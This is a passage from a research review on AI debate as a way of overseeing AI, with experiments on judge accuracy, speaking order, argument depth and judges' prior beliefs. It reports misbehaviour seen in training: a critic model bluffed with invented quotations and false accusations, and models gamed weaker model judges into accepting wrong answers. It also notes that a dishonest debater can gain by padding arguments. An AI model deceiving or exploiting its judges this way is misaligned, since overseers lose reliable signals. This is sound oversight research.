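TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

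Judge hacking can show up more clearly in MCC than in accuracy. Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Accuracy is 78% and MCC is 0.44. If Alice then learns to make all her answers more convincing, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 71%, but MCC falls to 0.15.

In preliminary runs with the usual judge, the third turn did not help, because Bob's critique was already enough to keep the judge reliable. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, MCC held up best with three turns and worst with Alice alone, and the accuracy of Alice's solutions followed the same order. Three turns with the weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate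 as two turns with the usual judge did.

In two-turn training with the weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and put his claims in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. With a third turn, Alice answered with capitals and accusations of her own, but the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics. Alice's chance to expose invented quotations may have helped, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

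Bob's dishonesty does not necessarily defeat the purpose of the training. Kenton and colleagues say they keep only Alice's first response after training, so the later turns matter only for the rewards they produce. They compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth, though they were still disappointed by his bluffing.

Another of their experiments suggests that a critic's knowledge can be hard to pass on to the judge. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers well when the researchers rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

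### Why rebuttals can matter more in training

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on the work of fixed models, with a proposer that had not been trained to fool the judge and a critic that had not been trained to make solutions look wrong. The judge often needed only a good first objection. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each verdict affected how the debaters would argue later.

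A rebuttal that rarely changes a verdict at the start of training can become important later. Suppose one critique in a hundred contains an invented quotation that fools the judge unless Alice can reply. At first, removing her reply changes at most 1% of the verdicts. But training rewards Bob for those critiques, so he will write more of them, until a large share of verdicts depends on whether Alice can reply. Elasky and colleagues therefore limit their finding to verdicts on fixed models and leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

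Rebuttals did not help Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges but did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened one, perhaps because the judges were weak in different ways. Elasky and colleagues' smallest judges made arithmetic mistakes even when they tried to check a claim. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model but stopped it from working through the problem, so it may still have been able to follow a correction that Alice spelled out.

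The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training, which is cheaper than actual training, by favouring the responses that did best with a judge. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge was a weaker model that gave a one-word answer with no reasoning.

On programming problems, favouring solutions that the judge liked made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on logic puzzles, but on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they reduced accuracy and made the proposer more likely to win. Selecting the most persuasive critiques and rebuttals made little difference. The main experiment used only 28 questions, but it suggests that extra turns can protect a judge from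 being exploited on some tasks and make judging worse on others.

### How quickly training hacks a judge

If hacking depends on how far the judge lags behind the debaters, developers could try to keep the judge ahead. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the judge's lead or its quality matters more. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems. Other models judged their solutions, and no opponent criticized them.

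The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Some of the wrong answers they accepted contained very simple errors. For example, a strong judge accepted a solution that correctly gave the numbers of pictures drawn by three children as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

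Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. When Wang trained the smaller model with a three-billion-parameter judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it rose from 16% to 47%. Judges of seven or eight billion parameters from three developers ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers, so size alone did not determine how often a judge was fooled.

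Giving the judge a larger size advantage over the model in training did not reliably slow the hacking. In one planned comparison, a judge 6.3 times as large as the model reached a set level of hacking after about 26 training steps, while a better judge only 4.9 times as large as its model took about 90. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters, but 12 combinations were too few to separate its effect statistically from that of relative size. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are far behind their models.

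### The advantage of speaking last

In Kenton and colleagues' two-turn training, Bob sees Alice's solution before he speaks, and she cannot reply. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in which the models took turns, so that the second speaker could answer the first within each round, and debates in which both wrote at the same time. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a single model judge. When they took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models.

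Some of this advantage may have come from how the debaters got their sides. One debater chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and it often argued against its own view to please that judge. The real judge was not told to hold those views, and models were less persuasive when they argued against their own beliefs. If the debater who chose also spoke first, as the procedure suggests, the first speaker had a disadvantage unrelated to speaking order.

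The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that taking turns did not significantly change accuracy compared with writing simultaneously, but judges could still favour the second speaker. If the right side wins 80% of debates when it speaks second and 60% when it speaks first, average accuracy across the two orders is 70%, which does not reveal the bias. In training with a fixed order, however, the bias always favours the same role.

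Speaking first can be an advantage when there is no judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models answered in turn and the majority decided. A strong model had more influence over two weaker ones when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

Evidence from human judges is limited. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about four detective stories. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with the side that accused the real culprit speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. Any difference in accuracy between the two orders could therefore reflect which stories were easier.

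### Whether people would respond the same way

That condition probably applies to people too, because a critic who is no better than a human judge at telling right answers from wrong ones has little to offer that judge. Some evidence from human judges also suggests that later replies add little. In Parrish and colleagues' second story experiment, people were no more accurate after reading counter-arguments. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain from judging AI work came at the first level of critique. However, readers in the first experiment could search the story, and nobody in the second was trying to mislead the judges.

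It is harder to predict whether a third turn in training would help with human judges. A person with enough time and knowledge to check Alice's solution may resemble the usual judge, which gained nothing from her reply. Someone facing a proof far beyond their ability may be closer to the weakened judge, but Bob's critique could also confuse them too much for the reply to help.

People and models also respond differently to debates. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges were overconfident while people were underconfident. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy but had mixed effects on weaker models. None of the training experiments used human judges. Bob's capitals and invented quotations worked on a particular model, and debaters trained against people might learn quite different tactics.

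## Models of a judge who avoids deep branches

Most researchers have decided in advance how much of an argument their judges will read. People who explore a large claim tree on their own must decide which claims to open and when to stop, and they may never reach the claim that settles the question. Economists and psychologists describe such behaviour with stochastic choice models, which give the probability that a person will choose each option, given its value and the effort it takes.

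No published study appears to have fitted a stochastic choice model to people judging recursive debates. In the closest work with human judges, Liu and colleagues test how judges respond to an argument's style, such as needless detail and technical jargon, but do not vary its depth. The depth model below is therefore an illustration with invented numbers.

### The logit rule and the cost of choosing

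Many stochastic choice models start from the logit rule. If two options have values *u* and *v*, a person picks the first with probability

P = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u* − *v*))).

When the two options have equal value, the person picks each half the time. The person picks the better option 73% of the time when its value is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. One justification for the rule is that an option's appeal varies from moment to moment for reasons an observer can't see. Another is that attention takes effort, so people sometimes miss the better option.

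In a decision tree, each choice also determines which choices come later. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, extend the logit rule to people who may dislike having to choose. In their model, a later choice between *n* options with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ is worth

log(exp(*u*₁) + … + exp(*u*ₙ)) − κ log *n*.

The first term grows with every added option, because each is another chance of finding something good. The second is a penalty for the number of options, scaled by κ. If all the options have the same value *u*, the expression equals *u* + (1 − κ) log *n*. Someone with a κ of zero always wants more options. When the options are equally good, someone with a κ of one doesn't care how many there are, and someone with a higher κ prefers fewer.

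In one of Fudenberg and Strzalecki's examples, a magazine reader without a subscription can skip dull issues but has to decide about each one. Subscribing removes those decisions. If price plays no part, a reader who would skip a quarter of the issues will probably subscribe if κ is above 0.42. Fudenberg and Strzalecki also show that people with κ above one prefer to put decisions off as long as possible.

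A judge with a high κ would avoid parts of a claim tree that require a lot of choosing. If κ is 1.72, every level offers two equally promising claims, and the judge weights all levels equally, each level adds a penalty of half a unit. With three claims per level, the penalty is about 0.79. A chain with only one claim per level has no penalty, however long it is, because log 1 is zero. The theory therefore explains why a judge might avoid branching, but a dislike of long chains would need a separate penalty. Because κ is a free parameter, the theory also doesn't predict how strongly real judges would avoid branching.

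### People stop searching before the end

Experiments on planning show that people leave parts of a decision tree unexplored. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen. Each box offered two moves, and each move won or lost points. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves, choosing among four to 256 possible sequences. The largest loss was 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, and a gain of 140 could come right after it.

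The volunteers found the best sequence less often when they had to plan more moves. In one three-move problem, they accepted a large loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same problem came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and so miss the gain.

Huys and colleagues compared several explanations by fitting models to the choices. A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their moves correctly. The best model predicted 91%. In that model, people could stop searching at any level, were more likely to stop after a large loss, and could also be drawn to boxes that had paid well before.

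Pruning means cutting off a branch without examining the rest of it. The estimated chance of stopping was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 volunteers, and they pruned about as much when it lowered their score as when it did not. People weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this general dislike of losses did not explain the pattern, since the evidence for pruning remained after the researchers allowed for it.

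A judge might similarly abandon a branch after encountering an unwelcome or implausible claim. For example, a correct argument about the melting ice cube has to include the surprising claim that the air bubble makes no difference to the water level. A judge who stops there never sees the support for it. This is only a conjecture, because the volunteers were collecting points and nobody was trying to persuade them.

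### A judge who may stop before the leaf

Suppose that one leaf decides a dispute and that the judge has to work down to it. At each level, the judge either goes on or stops and gives a verdict based on the surface of the argument, meaning whatever the judge has seen so far. When *h* levels remain, the chance of going down one more is

P(*h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 0.5*h*))).

This is the logit rule with going on worth 2 − 0.5*h* units more than stopping. The 2 stands for the judge's interest in finding out more, and each remaining level takes half a unit away. To reach the leaf in a tree of depth four, the judge must go on four times, and the chance of that is

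0.50 × 0.62 × 0.73 × 0.82 ≈ 0.19.

Suppose also that judges who reach the leaf are right 90% of the time and those who stop early are right 50% of the time. Accuracy at depth four is then 0.19 × 90% + 0.81 × 50%, or about 57%. The last column below shows accuracy if the surface of the debate favours the wrong side, so that judges who stop early are right only 40% of the time.

| Depth | Chance of taking the first step | Chance of reaching the leaf | Accuracy, neutral surface | Accuracy, misleading surface |
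|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 83% | 81% |
| 2 | 73% | 60% | 74% | 70% |
| 3 | 62% | 37% | 65% | 59% |
| 4 | 50% | 19% | 57% | 49% |

With a misleading surface and a depth of four, judges do slightly worse than a coin toss, although they would still be right 90% of the time if they reached the leaf. Accuracy falls here because fewer judges see the evidence that matters, not because errors build up across steps, as they did under Ought's weakest-link rule.

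### Who gains from a deeper argument

Write *a* for accuracy at the leaf, *s* for the accuracy of judges who stop early, and R for the chance of reaching the leaf. Overall accuracy is then

*s* + R(*a* − *s*).

Extra depth lowers R, so it lowers accuracy whenever judges do better at the leaf than at the surface, even if the surface favours the right side. With *s* at 60%, accuracy falls from 85% at depth one to 66% at depth four. A dishonest debater therefore has a reason to add unnecessary levels. With a neutral surface, that debater wins 17% of debates at depth one and 43% at depth four. Unlike an obfuscated argument, this padding works even if every added claim is easy to check.

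Depth helps the honest debater if the leaf itself is misleading, like the number 51, which looks prime but isn't. If judges are right 30% of the time at such a leaf and 60% at the surface, accuracy rises from 35% at depth one to 54% at depth four.

Splitting an argument further can also be worthwhile if it makes the leaf much easier to judge. Each new level multiplies the chance of reaching the leaf by P(*h*), so the leaf's advantage over the surface, *a* − *s*, has to grow by a factor of at least 1/P(*h*). Going from depth three to depth four requires the advantage to double. With a neutral surface, that means accuracy at the leaf has to rise from, say, 70% to 90% just to break even. Going from depth one to depth two requires the advantage to grow by 37%. Judges who are right 90% of the time at the leaf can't gain from that step, because even perfect accuracy would not make up for the judges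 who stop.

All this assumes that the judge can see how deep the tree goes. If the debaters reveal one level at a time, the judge cannot know in advance which trees are deep enough to avoid, but may still give up partway down.

### When the debaters choose the path

A judge in a recursive debate does not have to find the leaf, so accuracy in the example stays at 90% however deep the tree is. If avoidance is the main reason people do badly with deep arguments, recursive debate has a large advantage.

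*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge in much the same way. The modeled person takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. For simplicity, the paper assumes the protocol consults this person at the leaves of a tree. Their answers may be random or systematically wrong, but they don't have to find the path to a leaf.

However, the 90% may not hold when debaters pick the path, because they can steer towards leaves that the judge gets wrong or lacks the context to understand. The outcome then depends on which evidence the debaters select, rather than on whether the judge reaches the evidence.

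Michael and colleagues' judges did not choose branches, but they could end the debate whenever they liked. Those who stopped after one round may have wanted to avoid more reading, or they may have been confident enough to think another round was pointless. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from when judges stop unless they also vary how much argument remains.

### A judge with limited patience

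*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a judge who reads everything up to a fixed limit and reasons about it without mistakes. In the paper's "feature debates", the world is a list of features and the question is about some function of them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers and then take turns revealing features, up to *N* each. They never lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalize them.

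At the end, the judge works out the expected answer given the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it gets the higher reward. The judge's one simplification is to treat the features as if nobody had selected them strategically.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the correct answer wins. If it depends on even one more, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. More rounds therefore help this judge see the relevant evidence, whereas more levels discourage the judge in the depth model.

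Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of questions on which feature debates do badly. In the first, one side needs a much longer argument than the other. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, when each was equally likely to be on or off, and they are in fact all on. The honest debater has to reveal all ten to settle the question, while the dishonest debater only has to talk about something else. After five switches, the judge still puts the chance that all ten are on at 1 in 32, and after nine, at 1 in 2.

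In the second kind, the verdict stays uncertain until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the judge gives each answer a 50% chance until the last switch is revealed. If the judge expects almost all the switches to be off, each switch revealed to be on makes the judge confident in the opposite answer.

In the third kind, the dishonest debater can stall by revealing an unlikely problem that seems to ruin the honest case. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that repairs the case. If each problem takes three turns to repair, the dishonest debater can use up the judge's patience with very few arguments.

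Debates go better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. Each piece then changes the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for an answer to the probability against it) by a fixed amount. If the debaters use their strongest evidence first, it may be safe to stop early. Suppose the judge's log-odds in Alice's favour are 3, which is a probability of 95%. Bob has five arguments left, and his latest one moved the log-odds by 0.4, so none of the rest should be stronger. Together they can lower the log-odds by at most 2, which leaves Alice at 1, or 73%, so Bob can no longer win.

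Kovařík and Carey also suggest running a debate twice, with a different side speaking last each time. If skilled debaters leave the judge's estimate at 70% in one order and 40% in the other, they could do equally well with any answer in that range, and some of those answers must be at least 15 percentage points from the truth. Researchers can therefore detect some failures without knowing the right answer, though the guarantee assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

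### Judges trained to allow for selected evidence

A real judge might learn that debaters select evidence to suit themselves. In 2026, researchers tested the effect of this with a new version of the image experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*. The judge was a small image classifier that saw four of a picture's 36 cells. An agent named what the picture showed. In consultancy, the agent then chose all four cells. In debate, it took turns choosing cells with an opponent that tried to make the judge doubt the agent's answer.

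The researchers first used a judge trained on randomly chosen cells. As the agent got better at finding cells that would sway this judge, its answers in consultancy became 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate on six sets of images. Accuracy changed little in debate, but debate was never more than about three points more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over random cells, so the opponent seems mainly to have stopped the agent from exploiting the judge.

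The researchers then trained judges on cells that agents had chosen in order to influence them, and debate lost most of its advantage over consultancy. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the agent's answer, that answer was right 94% of the time in consultancy, 93% to 94% in two-turn debates and 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. The judge had mostly learned to believe the agent, but it still penalized lies that the visible cells exposed.

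The researchers had no clear explanation for the lower scores with four turns. They had each agent consider only six cells per turn in those debates to keep the total amount of searching equal, which may have made the agents play worse. The result is little evidence about the effect of depth, because every judge saw four cells and none had to follow a chain of claims.

Human judges probably resemble the first judge more than the trained ones, since nobody can put them through thousands of debates and correct them each time. This favours debate over consultancy when the judge is human. It also suggests that debate's measured advantage could shrink if judges learned to allow for how a consultant selects evidence. But these classifiers were given only pixels, and people may find it much harder to learn to do this with arguments.

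### Separating bias from sensitivity

A judge's accuracy depends on how well they can tell true claims from false ones and how readily they accept claims of either kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates these two factors. The essay *Can we trust the judge?* proposes applying the theory to debate by having people rate the truth of each subclaim, and their confidence in that rating, before they choose a winner.

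Let H be the share of true subclaims a judge accepts and F the share of false ones. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The judge's sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F).

The usual measure of bias is *c* = −½(*z*(H) + *z*(F)), which is positive for judges who tend to reject claims and negative for those who tend to accept them. A judge who accepts 84% of true subclaims and 16% of false ones has a *d*′ of 2 and no bias. A judge who accepts 98% of true subclaims and 50% of false ones also has a *d*′ of 2, but has a bias of −1. With equal numbers of true and false subclaims, the first judge is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. The second judge would be right more often if they were more sceptical, but simpler arguments might not help them.

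Ought's combined verdicts give a *d*′ of about 1.1 at depth one and about 1.5 at depth two. Bias was similar, at 0.9 and 1.0, so the small gain at depth two looks like better discrimination rather than a change in caution. But if judges had accepted one more false claim at depth two, *d*′ would have been 1.2.

The essay also proposes measuring how well a judge's confidence separates their right ratings from their wrong ones, on the same scale as *d*′. A judge who scores far below their *d*′ on this measure can tell true subclaims from false ones fairly well but doesn't know when to trust their own judgement. The essay presents no data on this measure.

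It also mixes figures from two different tasks when it equates a *d*′ of 1 with about 75% accuracy and a *d*′ of 2 with about 84%. Unbiased judges who rate one claim at a time would be right 69% of the time at a *d*′ of 1 and 84% at a *d*′ of 2. If they chose between one true and one false claim, as in a debate, they would be right 76% and 92% of the time.

### Data that could tell the models apart

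A fall in accuracy with depth would fit several models. Huys and colleagues' results suggest one in which judges have the same chance of stopping at every level unless they meet something unwelcome. Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, describes a person who looks a fixed number of stages ahead perfectly and treats everything beyond as unpredictable. In an extreme version, a judge who looks two levels ahead would always reach a leaf within that range and never start on a deeper tree. The models then differ in how often judges reach the leaf:

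| Judge | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids deep subtrees | 82% | 60% | 37% | 19% |
| Equally likely to stop at each level | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| Looks two levels ahead | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ke's decision maker revises plans while moving through the tree, so a less extreme version might take a first step for some other reason and then see the leaf.

To compare these models, researchers could place the same leaf under one, two, three or four levels of argument, randomly assign people to the versions, and record every claim they open. Recording only verdicts would require many more judges. At depth four, the first two models in the table predict accuracies of 57% and 68%, assuming a neutral surface and 90% accuracy at the leaf, and it would take about 170 judges to tell these apart reliably. The same models predict that 19% and 45% of judges reach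 the leaf, a difference that about 25 judges would be enough to detect.

The most useful observation is whether judges take the first step. A judge who avoids depth takes it 82% of the time when the branch is one level deep and 50% when it is four levels deep, while a judge with a constant chance of stopping takes it equally often at every depth. Later steps can mislead because more persistent judges are more likely to reach them. Suppose half the judges continue 95% of the time at every level and the other half continue 50% of the time. Then 73% of all judges take the first step, but 79% of those take the second. Judges would seem to become more willing to continue as they neared the leaf, even though no judge's behaviour had changed.

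An experiment could test for choice aversion by varying the number of claims at each level separately from the number of levels. Under Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, judges would avoid branches with more alternatives, but not longer chains with no alternatives. If judges also avoid the longer chains, they dislike reading the claims as well as choosing between them.

Researchers could also require some judges to open the leaf. If their accuracy stays at 90% at every depth, avoidance explains the decline among judges who are free to stop. If it falls with depth, the judges are making mistakes or losing the context. Researchers could test the simplification in Kovařík and Carey's model by telling some judges that the debaters picked the evidence strategically.

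Detecting bias towards one side requires a different comparison. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a Brown University project, moves the same kind of argument from one side to the other and checks whether the winner changes. To test depth this way, researchers would give the longer argument to the right side in half the debates and to the wrong side in the rest. Whether or not it is right, the side with the longer argument will lose more often if judges distrust long arguments and win more often if long arguments impress them. In the second case, a debater could gain votes just by adding levels.

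## Judges who start with mistaken beliefs, alone and in juries

A judge may favour one side because of how it argues or because of what the judge believed before the debate. The story experiments could not test the effect of earlier beliefs, because the judges had no firm views about stories they had never read. In two later experiments, researchers recruited people who already had views on the subject, some of which were mistaken, and recorded their answers before and after a debate.

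### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

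Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and judges could question either copy. The consultancies used a single copy. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and judges could not look up any of it.

Each method produced 448 verdicts. The table gives accuracy before and after.

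| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). Both groups improved by about seven points during debates, but they responded differently to consultants. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 60% of mainstream judges gave up their answer, compared with 39% of sceptics. It is uncertain whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on a judge's views. A test of this that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person gave a *p*-value of 0.13.

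Across both groups, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 63% when the consultant was wrong. Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

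Sceptics began only two points less accurate than mainstream judges in the debates and four points less in the consultancies, so their general outlook seems to have had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. Judges who began with a wrong answer are better evidence of how debate affects mistaken beliefs. They were less likely to correct their answer if they had been more confident in it. After a debate, 62% of those with low initial confidence switched to the right answer, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence.

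Differences between the judges could account for some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They began at about the same accuracy, but they may have been better at using any argument they read.

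The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human verdicts on claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

### AI judges that imitate people

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while imitating each human judge's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating and 77.3% if they did not. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

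The researchers suggest that AI judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI, but these judges did not closely imitate the people they were matched with. After debates, an AI judge gave the same verdict as the matching person 66% of the time. That is only slightly more than the roughly 61% expected from two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. Irving and colleagues' proposal to train a model that predicts human verdicts would need much closer agreement. GPT-4o was also judging copies of itself, on a subject it may have known well from training, so its accuracy is weak evidence about judges who know less than the debaters.

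### Debates about unfamiliar science

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, controlled nuclear fusion and mirror molecules. They recruited people online and analysed 507 human verdicts.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. This choice showed whether the participant began with the right general belief or a mistaken one. The researchers wanted about half of each, so they randomly removed some responses where one group was too large. The main debate condition ended up with 47 people who held the right belief and 45 who held the mistaken one, while consultancy had 48 with the right belief and 32 with the mistaken one.

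Participants then answered a narrower question on the same topic. For supersonic aircraft, one question was about US policy in the 1970s. The right answer was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will naturally prefer the wrong answer. Across the study, participants' general beliefs matched their narrower answers 67% of the time.

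The participant then read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with up to 100 words per turn, and answered the same question again. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

In debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 of 80 judges switching to the right answer and 18 away from it. Consultancy still raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

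The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's effect, because this group started unusually low. Two other groups, with 232 people in total, read the same kind of debate before a discussion, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of ten points. In groups of this size, chance could also explain the gap between the final accuracies of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. The evidence for debate's advantage comes mainly from how many people changed their minds in each direction.

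Accuracy rose the most among people who began with the mistaken general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with the right belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither gain was significant on its own, and people who start lower have more room to improve. But those with mistaken beliefs stayed below 50% in every version of the experiment, so most of them still chose the wrong side after reading both sides' arguments.

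Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. For example, some participants read the debate about US policy and then answered a question about an accident in 2000 involving a supersonic aircraft. Participants in this condition were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Because this was similar to the 57.6% in the main condition, the researchers took it as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, the plausible range for the difference between the two figures runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so the experiment can't establish whether it does.

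### Why accuracy was lower than in the story debates

Human judges were right 88% of the time in Khan and colleagues' story debates, but they had quotes that software had checked. Carro and colleagues' judges had to rely on what the debaters told them. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976, and the other answered that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has never heard of Concorde cannot check which debater is right.

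The rules may have made lying harder than it would be in practice. To keep the two sides distinct, the researchers required the dishonest debater to argue in line with the false general statement, which meant denying that supersonic aircraft worked. A debater free to choose a strategy could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about the policy.

Carro and colleagues describe their task as "structurally simple". The questions were hard because they concerned unfamiliar facts, not because they required many steps of reasoning. Their results therefore show how people judge short factual disputes, but provide little evidence about how they judge deep claim trees. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them.

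### Model judges with beliefs from a prompt

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. Most of the larger models were already 85% to 93% accurate before debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

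Carro and colleagues created model judges with mistaken beliefs by writing a general belief into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever belief the prompt gave it, so its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was right and fell from 13% to 8% when it was mistaken.

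These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how debate changes their judgments. The prompt told the model to answer from the given perspective but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model may have kept its assigned belief because the arguments were too weak to change its answer, or because it was following the instruction to answer from that perspective. The human participants had real beliefs and no such conflicting instructions, so the contrast between people and weaker models in the paper's title is less certain than the human result.

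### What 58% accuracy would mean in training

Suppose that in training the winner of a debate receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If judges are right 58% of the time, the honest side receives 0.58 on average and the dishonest side 0.42. The honest side's lead is then 0.16, compared with 0.76 when judges are right 88% of the time. If mistakes were random, collecting more verdicts would make up for the smaller lead. The majority of about 100 independent verdicts on a question would be right 95% of the time, while judges who are right 88% of the time would need only three verdicts to reach that accuracy.

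Adding judges does not cancel out mistakes that come from a shared belief. Among the 324 people who read debates and then judged the same question, those with the right general belief answered correctly 70% of the time and those with the mistaken one 44% of the time. If all the judges held the mistaken belief, a dishonest debater would earn an average reward of 0.56 and an honest one 0.44. Training would then teach the model to defend the popular falsehood, and extra verdicts would only make that training signal more consistent.

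The same figures show how common a misconception must be for the wrong side to win on average. Before reading a debate, people with the right general belief chose the right answer 65% of the time, and those with the mistaken one did so 28% of the time. At those rates, the wrong side wins if more than 40% of judges hold the mistaken belief. After a debate, that threshold rises to 77%. These thresholds come from a small set of questions and would differ elsewhere, but they suggest that debate can protect training against many misconceptions, though not against nearly universal ones.

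Developers could also use only confident verdicts. In part of Carro and colleagues' sample, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cutoff to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and kept 28% of the verdicts. This improvement is useful if developers have enough human time available to discard most verdicts, but filtering by confidence does little about mistaken beliefs that judges hold confidently.

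### The jury theorem

Another way to improve a weak signal is to have several people judge each debate and take a vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, gives the conditions under which this works. Suppose that *n* jurors, with *n* odd, are each right with probability *p* and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

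Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

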